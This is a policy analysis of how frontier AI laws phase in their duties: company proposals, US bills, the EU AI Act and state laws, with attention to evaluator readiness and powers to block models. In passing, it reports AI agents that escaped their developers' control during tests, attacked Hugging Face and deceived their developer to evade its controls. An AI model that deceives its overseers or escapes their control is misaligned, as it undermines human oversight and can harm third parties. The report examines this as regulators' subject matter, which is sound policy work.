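### Anthropic: an outside evaluator within six months

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published the same month, would require every covered developer to begin regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of enactment. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of evaluators doesn't yet exist, so it asks evaluators to do only a task that a small organisation could plausibly do.

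The developer would first run its own tests for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would publish a report on those risks at least every six months. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, work with the developer's most capable models, question its staff, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the main conclusions. The evaluator would form its own view of the risks but would not have to repeat every test, so it would need fewer people than a full replication would.

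OpenAI and Anthropic propose building evaluation capacity in opposite orders. OpenAI would start with a government tester and have it certify private assessors. Anthropic would start with private evaluators, and a government body could later supplement them or take over their work.

Six months is very little time to set up the safeguards that private evaluation needs. Anthropic warns that companies may shop for the most generous evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. It also suggests exploring a licensing system and paying evaluators from a common fund. It gives no date for any of these measures. In the first year or two, developers would probably choose and pay their own reviewers while an agency was still writing the standards.

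Anthropic partly makes up for this by placing the risk of a poor evaluation on the developer. Under one of its enforcement options, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, an agency could prohibit the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrected the problem. Developers would therefore have good reason to give evaluators access early. Under OpenAI's plan, by contrast, a shortage of evaluators has no consequences for the developer. But Anthropic's option could also penalize a company that had looked for a qualified evaluator and found none available, because the framework lacks the European code's exception for developers in that position.

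Anthropic was more tentative about blocking releases than Khan, who described the framework as letting the government block or reverse deployments. Anthropic wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to stop or deter dangerous releases, set out several options, and suggested that legislators might begin with a lighter model and revisit it as capabilities and evaluators improved. It did not propose a date or an event for revisiting it. Any version of the framework would include penalties for lying, skipping a required evaluation or failing to report an incident.

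By November Anthropic had turned its ideas into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes what it calls an early, private draft. Under that draft, only the Commerce Department could act to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

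If the summary is accurate, the draft is weaker than the strongest option in the June framework. A missing or rushed evaluation would no longer be enough to stop a release, since the government would need evidence of an impending catastrophe. Automated research is also no longer a ground for a halt. Baker Botts adds that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage on the scale in the draft. A judge could still act, because the test concerns future risk, but the lack of such incidents shows that the government could expect to use the power only rarely.

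Anthropic, too, would benefit from its own proposal. It already publishes risk reports and invites outsiders to review them, so an early deadline would burden it less than a competitor starting from nothing. The court procedure would also protect it from a repeat of the export controls that blocked its Mythos and Fable models. There is a respectable public case for making officials go to a judge first, but Anthropic, which lost sales to those controls, also has a commercial interest in the requirement.

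### The FRONTIER Act: a calendar with one condition

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed timetable of any bill in Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and divides their developers into three groups by size. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period.

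Several provisions, including the bill's limits on state law, would take effect on enactment. A developer of any size would have to publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including the results of its risk assessments. It would also have 24 hours to tell law enforcement about any critical safety incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order against a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines using the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The order could cover training and internal use as well as release.

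Most schemes add blocking power last, but this bill grants it from the first day, though only for emergencies. A provisional order to stop a model would take effect as soon as officials served it on the developer. It would lapse within 45 days unless the secretary replaced it with a final order based on written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The developer could apply for a hearing, which the secretary would have to hold and decide within 30 days, and could challenge a final order in court. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would require a judge to rule before officials could stop a model.

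An emergency power makes sense before the other duties are ready, because a dangerous model could appear before then. But the government would have the least information at that stage. In the first months there would be no licensed verifiers, and the only compulsory incident reports would be those to law enforcement about imminent danger. The bill requires the secretary to apply published technical methods before making a final finding, but only if any exist. Early orders could therefore rest largely on company reports, voluntary tests and intelligence.

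The same section would prohibit every federal official, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. So the bill would replace the administration's improvised methods from the start, even if the rest of the timetable changed.

After 180 days, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue rules on safety frameworks, licensing verifiers, and which changes to a model count as substantial. The under secretary would also have to open a confidential channel for incident reports. Developers would have to report other critical incidents through that channel within 72 hours, so this wider duty would in practice begin when the channel opened.

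After one year, large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, and hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. Because the framework and the auditor are due on the same day, an auditor who started at once would have almost no record of compliance to examine. A later date for the first audit would have few drawbacks and produce a more useful report.

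These one-year dates would apply even if the under secretary issued the rules late. The bill itself lists nine things a framework must describe, such as the company's risk thresholds and its protection of model weights, so a developer could write one without waiting for the rules. This avoids the problem with CIRCIA, where companies don't have to report until CISA finishes its definitions.

The most demanding duty would start one year after the under secretary first licensed an independent verification organisation with capacity to take on a client. Very large developers would then have to retain a licensed organisation to judge whether their controls were good enough, as well as whether they followed their own frameworks. The organisation would report at least every six months.

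Suppose Congress enacted the bill on 1 July 2027. The rules would be due on 28 December 2027, and the frameworks and audits on 1 July 2028. If the under secretary granted the first licence six months after issuing the rules, very large developers would need a verifier by the middle of 2029. If the rules came a year late, the verifier deadline would move to the middle of 2030, but the framework and audit deadlines would not change.

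The trigger could come too early or too late. The deadline would start running for every very large developer once a single verifier was available, even if that verifier had room for only one client. If five companies qualified and only two could find a verifier within the year, the other three would face fines of up to $1 million a day for a shortage they hadn't caused.

But the under secretary might also never grant a first licence. The bill sets no deadline for granting one, and the under secretary must first find every element of an applicant's plan adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses are acceptably safe. Given the state of the field, a conscientious official might refuse every applicant for years, and a hostile one could give the same reasons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, would report each year on the number of verifiers and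 their capacity, which would reveal a delay but not end it.

The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. More companies would come under the law as they grew, but if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to them.

The FRONTIER Act also sets deadlines for an office that doesn't exist and authorises no money for it beyond a registration fee, which may only cover the cost of registration. The sponsors' June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, combined a duty on large developers to report serious incidents with a legal basis and funding for CAISI, according to FedScoop. The CAISI funding is now in a separate House bill. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, the office would have very few people to meet its 180-day deadline.

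Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill. She released a section-by-section summary on 19 November but not the full text, which was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

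The reported changes affect what developers must do more than when they must start. But if the new audit duty kept the original one-year date, auditors would have to examine progress towards recursive self-improvement before there was an accepted way to measure it. OpenAI also treats that risk as urgent, but it wants CAISI to develop the measurements before private assessors use them. A disclosure duty alone could start earlier, since a company doesn't need an agreed score to describe how much of its research its models are doing.

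### Bills that start with government review

The American AI Security Act skips the disclosure stage. The bill, from Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the Commerce Department write regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would then give the NSA access to each covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, unless the review ran past its deadline.

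OpenAI would postpone this bill's first major duty until CAISI was ready. Gottheimer says the bill is meant to make sure "we can safely deploy AI" and denies that it would stop AI development, according to New Jersey 101.5. The sponsors can justify the speed more easily than they could with CAISI, because the NSA already has cleared staff and classified computers. But the Commerce Department's regulations would first have to define the covered models, and the NSA would have to assign people to the work. If it assigned too few, the bill would let models through unreviewed, so this proposal also depends on capacity even though it has no formal readiness condition.

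An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), sets a much shorter timetable. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. Under the text reproduced by Congress.wiki, the Energy Department would have 90 days to establish an evaluation programme. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting the bill's requirements, which include providing detailed information about the system's training and design. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

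Ninety days would barely be enough to advertise and fill the senior posts. If the programme opened late, the law would already prohibit developers from releasing anything without complying, but they might not know how to comply. If it opened on time with a few borrowed staff, the department would collect some of the industry's most valuable secrets before it had a tested way to protect or use them. The bill shows the risk of a fixed date most clearly because the penalty is severe and the preparation time is short.

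| Proposal | First duty for developers | Date or trigger for outside evaluation | Evaluator | Blocking power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Duties copied from state laws, no date given | Government tests once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity | CAISI, with certified private assessors for periodic reviews | None |
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Publish a safety framework and risk reports, no date given | Six months after enactment (framework) | Private evaluators, perhaps a government body later | Several options in the framework; a federal judge at Commerce's request in the draft |
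| FRONTIER Act, July text | Publish a report with each new model and tell law enforcement of imminent dangers, from enactment | Audit after one year; verification one year after the first suitable licence | Independent auditor, then a licensed verifier for very large developers | Commerce secretary, by emergency order, from enactment |
| American AI Security Act | Give the NSA access before release | After Commerce writes the regulations | NSA | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations, unless the review is late |
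| S. 2938 | Supply information to the Energy Department | Programme due 90 days after enactment | Energy Department | No deployment without compliance |

### After the midterm elections

The bills in the table lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and can change any of the dates when they do. Democrats won both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and that they will hold the Senate by 56 to 44.

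Trahan and Gottheimer will then be in the majority, but they will still need Republican votes to pass a law. Opponents in the Senate can usually hold up a bill that has fewer than 60 supporters, and neither chamber's majority is large enough to override a veto by a president who has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Among Republicans, Lawler has co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, but Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

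Committee jurisdiction may also affect the order. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. The House Science Committee approved the bill that would fund CAISI, while the American AI Security Act went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. If the duty to undergo testing passed in one bill and the money for testers stalled in another, the mandate would start before the evaluator was ready, even though nobody had proposed that order.

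The Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reporting, government authority to halt catastrophically risky models, and liability rules. Its proposal combines incident reporting, which is easy to start, with the strongest government power, the authority to halt models, much as the FRONTIER Act does in its first year.

### A fixed date or a readiness condition?

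If the duties start on a fixed date, companies know when to prepare and Congress has a reason to fund the evaluator beforehand. But the evaluator may not be ready by then, in which case developers pay for poor tests or wait in a queue. Requiring the evaluator to be ready first prevents this, but the official responsible may never declare that it is.

The best start date for the duty depends on how much harm starting too late does compared with starting too early. Suppose, using invented figures, that the evaluator is equally likely to become ready at any time between 6 and 30 months after enactment. Each month that the duty waits after the evaluator is ready does the public 1 unit of harm, and each month that it applies too early does 3. Postponing the date reduces the expected harm until the chance that the evaluator is already ready reaches 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, which happens at 24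 months. With that date, the duty has an expected 6.75 months of unnecessary delay and 0.75 months of applying too early, so the total expected harm is 6.75 + (3 × 0.75) = 9 units.

Starting some duties early does little harm. For publishing a safety framework, the harm might be only 0.2 units a month, and the best date would then be 10 months after enactment. A single date for every duty would therefore be wrong for most of them, which supports the FRONTIER Act's separate treatment of frameworks and verification. The calculation also suggests that 90 days is too soon for a compulsory government test unless delay is far more dangerous than bad testing, as people who expect a catastrophic model within a year may believe.

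In this example, a readiness condition would cause no loss if an honest official declared it met as soon as the evaluator was ready. If the official instead said nothing and the duty took effect ten years late, the loss would be 120 units. The condition would therefore be worse than the 24-month date if the chance of the official staying silent was above 9/120, or 7.5 per cent. Few people would put the chance below that threshold, given CAISI's unsettled leadership.

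A final date removes most of that risk. If there were a one in five chance that the official stayed silent, the condition alone would have an expected cost of 24 units. Starting the duty after 30 months regardless would reduce the expected cost to 2.4 units, because the wait would average 12 months if the official stayed silent.

The choice of rule affects how quickly the evaluator becomes ready, although the example assumes it doesn't. A date encourages hiring, whereas a condition with no date rewards a developer for restricting evaluators' access, recruiting their best staff or lobbying against their budget. But if a date seems unrealistic from the start, companies may bet on an extension and not prepare.

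It also matters who declares the evaluator ready, and on what evidence. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is the grant of a licence, which outsiders can see, but one official appointed by the commerce secretary decides whether to grant it. Congress could turn OpenAI's list of preparations into a test that leaves less discretion. For example, the duty might start 90 days after the GAO confirmed that CAISI had working classified computing and had completed five full reviews on time under its voluntary agreements. The GAO works for Congress, so an administration could not delay the mandate simply by withholding a declaration, though it could still deny CAISI the staff it needs.

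A final date would deal with that, provided the law specified what developers had to do if the evaluator still wasn't ready. Frameworks and audits can begin on a fixed date because the developer does most of the work, and somebody other than the responsible agency can enforce them. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opted in sue over missing frameworks and audits. But the under secretary would be allowed, not required, to write the procedures for opting in, so an official who disliked the law might be able to delay state enforcement as well. Congress could put the procedures in the statute instead.

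## How have the European Union and American states phased in their duties?

The European Union and several American states have passed frontier AI laws with staged timetables. The EU made its duties for general-purpose models binding a year before anyone could fine a developer for ignoring them. California began with disclosure duties, backed by fines from the first day, and is now setting up a regulated profession of auditors. Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028. None of these laws requires a developer to wait for a government test before releasing a model.

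### The EU timetable for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before most of the Act was due to apply. According to *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025), legislators chose the earlier date because the technology was advancing and spreading quickly.

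Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the models against attack.

The EU's AI Act imposed legal duties on providers of general-purpose models a year before they could be fined. *Article 113*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the chapter on these models from August 2025 but delays Article 101, which contains the fines. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the providers, used that year for "technical compliance dialogues", in which providers described how they handled risks and the office suggested improvements, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

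On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, have the model withdrawn or recalled, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with sales of €20 billion. The EU can therefore block a model, but only a particular one and for a stated reason, and providers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

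Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU AI Act* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than a week too late to qualify for the longer period.

The table sets this timetable beside the one for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, which the EU changed in 2026.

| Date | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
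|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new models | |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the duties | Original start for listed uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2027 | Models from before August 2025 must comply | Original start for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 December 2027 | | New start for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | | New start for AI in regulated products |

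### A voluntary code for a compulsory duty

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks but gives little detail about how. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to supply that detail, consulting companies and other groups. They published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties began.

Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. Suppose two developers each release a model that could help someone break into computer networks. Both must assess and reduce that risk. If only one has signed, it can follow the steps in the code's safety chapter and show the AI Office its records, while the other must work out its own method and convince the AI Office that it satisfies the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, offers signatories less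 paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of complying.

The code eased the transition because it resembled what the leading companies were already doing. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by Oxford researchers, who found that companies' published safety frameworks closely matched the code's safety measures. A developer could therefore reuse much of its voluntary work to comply with the law.

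The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. TechInformed reported that xAI criticized the rest of the code for "overreach" and that no Chinese company was on the list.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. Meta remains bound by the Act itself. By refusing, it gave up the simpler route to compliance but avoided any commitment that the code adds to the law.

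Outside testing may be one of those commitments. CSIS reads the Act as requiring evaluation but letting the provider do it internally. The code requires outside evaluators unless the provider can't find suitable ones or the model is similar to one already considered safe enough. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described the use of outside experts as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Meta must hire evaluators too if she is right. Under CSIS's reading, a company can avoid the requirement by not signing, so the EU's rule on third-party evaluation is still partly voluntary. A court may have to settle this if the Commission penalises a non-signatory that tested its models only in-house.

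### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative".

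One set of the AI Office's formal questions concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, and the office can evaluate the model itself if its answers aren't enough.

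By then the office also had a panel of 60 independent scientists, a scientific adviser to help with model testing, and a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Whether it will have enough staff is less certain. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the advocacy group Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget too small and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

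The hacking incidents of summer 2026 were the first serious test. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents had been doing. Even a large fine can't make a developer report an incident it hasn't noticed.

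By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

It isn't clear that the Act covers what happened. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute its reach. The Act exempts some research, and the agents broke out during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the duties the EU has phased in will miss some of the harm a model can do before release.

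In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other groups argued that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these claims. The Commission has had the legal right to test models since August, but it needs people and equipment to do so.

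### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The EU kept its dates for general-purpose models but postponed those for high-risk systems. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law, part of the Digital Omnibus package, took effect on 27 July and delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products. Lawfare notes that the proposal for this law did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

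Missing technical standards were a large part of the reason. For instance, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but a company that makes software for ranking job applicants needs to know how to measure accuracy and what level is good enough. European standards bodies were supposed to write standards that answered such questions, and a company that followed them could presume that its product complied. In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies ran late. The organisations that would inspect some of the products weren't ready either.

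The general-purpose rules didn't depend on those standards. The code had to suit a few dozen companies with broadly similar products, and it could draw on frameworks those companies had already written. High-risk systems range from exam-marking software to medical devices, and many of their makers had never written a safety framework. If the code had failed, the Act would also have let the Commission issue common rules instead. The Commission could similarly have written specifications for high-risk systems, but legislators chose to move the date.

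In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the new start date to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date for listed uses. The duties could then have begun sooner if the standards had arrived early. The adopted text instead has fixed dates, which companies can plan around, but legislators will face the same choice again if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

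Postponement costs companies that prepared on time. The Act's recitals, its explanatory notes, encouraged providers of high-risk systems to start complying early, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* shows. Based on Renda and colleagues' 2021 cost estimates, a company with a quality management system running by August 2026 would spend about €95,000 on maintenance before the law required the system. If it borrowed the €193,000 to €330,000 set-up cost at 5 per cent, paying 16 months early would add €13,000 to €22,000 in interest.

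That comes to between €108,000 and €117,000, which a competitor that did nothing has saved. The prepared company may lose more if the final standards differ from its guesses. Redoing a quarter of the set-up work, for instance, would add €48,000 to €83,000. Some of this money isn't wasted, because the system may catch faults or reassure customers in the meantime.

Postponement could also weaken the next deadline, which could do more damage than any of these sums. A company that saw its competitors gain by waiting has less reason to prepare for December 2027, and if enough companies wait, legislators will face pressure to postpone again. A frontier AI law could avoid some of this damage by promising companies that comply early that their existing systems will be accepted for two years after the standards appear.

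### American states: from disclosure to outside checks

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Before deploying a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety assessment results. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). California's law is clearer about internal use than the EU's rules, whose application to such use lawyers still dispute.

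SB 53 is a disclosure law. It does not require outside testing of the model or an outside audit of the company, and the developer need only disclose whether it used an outside assessor. However, a large developer that skips a test promised in its framework can face a fine.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires only disclosure. CSIS found that under the final text, as under SB 53, developers need only say whether they used a third party, and that legislators dropped the whistleblower protections in an earlier version. Companies got a year's notice in New York, compared with three months in California. The extra time probably matters little to the largest developers, which will have complied with SB 53 for a year by then.

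Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. CSIS groups this duty with third-party model evaluations, but an auditor could check that a company had followed its framework without testing any of its models. What auditors have to examine will determine whether Illinois gets independent evidence about the models. A Michigan bill would also require outside assessment, but CSIS thinks legislators might still soften or remove the provision, as California did.

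In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains what the laws do.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state. These auditors may not review their own earlier work or audit a company if a financial or other interest would likely impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at that company for the subject of the audit. Each report must describe the audit's limits, any deficiencies and how the company should fix them.

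SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier for auditors. An auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks can become a state-designated "independent verification organisation". Developers have a modest reason to hire one, because if someone sues over harm from a model, having had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. To limit duplicate work, SB 813 also requires the state to accept similar audits that a company has already paid for, once someone has checked for gaps.

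| Law | When it starts | What it requires of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | January 2026 | Disclosure, and compliance with the developer's own framework |
| RAISE Act, New York | January 2027 | Disclosure |
| SB 315, Illinois | Audits from 2028 | Annual independent audit |
| SB 813, California | Criteria for verification organisations due May 2027 | Nothing; auditors can apply for state designation |
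| AB 1405, California | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | Nothing; auditors must register and meet independence rules |

Illinois will require developers to buy audits, and California will regulate auditors. Auditors who register early in California could use the credential to win work in Illinois. But the first Illinois audits are due in 2028, a year before California makes registration compulsory. California's rules also cover only audits of compliance with its own laws. In the first year, some developers may hire auditors that no state has vetted, unless Illinois sets its own requirements.

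The new rules also let developers choose and pay their own auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, acknowledges this conflict of interest. The rules can exclude an auditor that owns shares in its client, but they do much less about one that wants more work from the client.

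### California speeds up

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered his officials to carry them out faster. Mondaq reports that the order made some deadlines about a year earlier. The state now has until 1 May 2027, less than eight months after the signing, to decide what an auditor must prove to qualify as a verification organisation. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for the auditors' registry.

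The EU responded to missing standards in the opposite way. California will have to judge auditors' competence while researchers still disagree about how to test for some of the dangers, especially loss of control. If officials set vague criteria to meet the date, weak auditors could obtain a state credential that developers could cite in court. Officials could instead start by designating organisations only for subjects with established tests, such as hacking, and add other subjects later.

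The order also asked experts to recommend changes to the law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the options they were to consider included placing verification organisations inside developers' offices and widening the definition of a "critical safety incident" to cover cases such as the attack on Hugging Face. The second option points to a gap in SB 53, which currently counts a developer's loss of control over a model if it results in death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It might have qualified on other grounds, such as the agents deceiving their developer to get around its controls, but a company's lawyers could reasonably have disagreed.

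Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for every AI company and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These changes would turn a disclosure law into something closer to a licensing regime within about two years. But the legislature would have to pass the main ones, and Newsom leaves office in January.

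Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted in February that audit requirements might return under the next governor. The debate over them returned sooner than he expected. California's experience is some evidence that legislators will not stop at disclosure, although the hacking incidents may have done more to revive the idea of requiring audits than a year of published frameworks did.

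### The Carnegie study of SB 53's first year

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), written when SB 53 passed, described the law's disclosure rules as a way to generate evidence. Both authors later contributed to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study, which develops the argument. A disclosure law makes companies reveal what they know, so legislators who fear acting too early or too late can base the next law on better information. Companies design their own safeguards and publish the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims.

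The study treats SB 53 as a critical first step and finds that California needs to do more in three areas after the first year: strengthening the organisations that evaluate models, making sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and preparing for AI that automates AI research. Officials would use the first two to verify what companies tell them, so California's approach so far relies more on trusting companies than on checking their claims.

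Some of the study's contributors have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the 2025 state report that first proposed it, and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the study's advisers, has moved to OpenAI. This is some reason to discount the study's praise for SB 53, but the gaps it identifies are more persuasive because the contributors had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

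Outsiders can't yet tell whether disclosure has produced evidence for later rules, as the argument predicts. The clearest possible example is the proposed change to the definition of an incident, since officials could see from a real case what the old wording might miss. But the public learned about the attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and the attack would probably have prompted calls for new rules even without SB 53. Officials may already have learned a good deal from incident reports, but the state's first anonymized summary of them isn't due until 2027.

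SB 53's design limits the evidence too. A company chooses most of what its framework covers and which tests to describe, so two companies' reports may not be comparable. If one reports that its model solved 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and another reports 60 per cent on a different set, a legislator can't tell which model is more dangerous. The state could have every developer report results on a few common tasks, which would make the reports more useful without requiring outside tests.

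### Have the laws made AI safer?

The duties that the EU and California introduced for frontier developers began on time, and most of the leading companies cooperated and kept releasing models. But legislators had mostly required things that the companies already did. CSIS found that modest state bills mirroring industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. The high-risk rules, which required more from companies with less experience, ran into trouble before they took effect. The easy introduction of a duty to publish a safety framework is therefore weak evidence that mandatory outside testing would be as easy to introduce.

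There is very little evidence on whether the laws have reduced the risk of harm. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for six months and the EU's duties for nearly a year. Neither law prevented it, but they may have prevented other incidents or made this one less serious. The Commission also couldn't fine anyone until August, so the attack is weak evidence of how the EU's rules work when they are backed by penalties.

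Counting reported incidents won't establish whether a law is working, because a reporting duty changes how many incidents people hear about. Suppose that 100 incidents happen in the year before a law and companies report 30 per cent of them. In the next year, the law prevents 30 incidents and raises the reporting rate to 60 per cent. Reports rise from 30 to 42, although incidents fall from 100 to 70. Models are also becoming more capable each year, which could increase the number of incidents even if the law is working.

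The usual way to measure a law's effect, comparing places with and without it, works poorly here because a few companies sell much the same models everywhere. If Anthropic improves its safeguards to comply with California law, its customers in Texas benefit too. Comparing companies that signed the European code with those that didn't is no better, because there are few companies and the more careful ones may have been more willing to sign.

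A more useful measure might be how long a developer takes to notice that its own model has attacked someone. OpenAI took at least five days to notice the attack on Hugging Face. If regulators recorded this delay for every incident, they could see whether it was shrinking, and changes in how many incidents companies report would distort the measure less. It would still leave out incidents that nobody traced. From 2028, the Illinois audits should provide regular independent evidence of whether developers follow their safety frameworks, though not of whether those frameworks work.

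## What happens to existing rules, agreements and models when the new regime starts?

In a federal testing law, Congress would have to decide which of developers' existing duties under state law end and when, whether government bodies that test models under voluntary agreements keep the access developers now give them, and whether models that millions of people already use need to be tested. Poor decisions could leave the public with less oversight in the first year of the mandate than it had before.

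### The gap between state and federal law

Federal law can displace state law on the same subject (preemption). Congress can end a state duty on the day a bill becomes law, but test methods and qualified evaluators take years to develop. Khan sees this mismatch as the most serious risk in OpenAI's blueprint, because the state rules could disappear before the federal ones worked.

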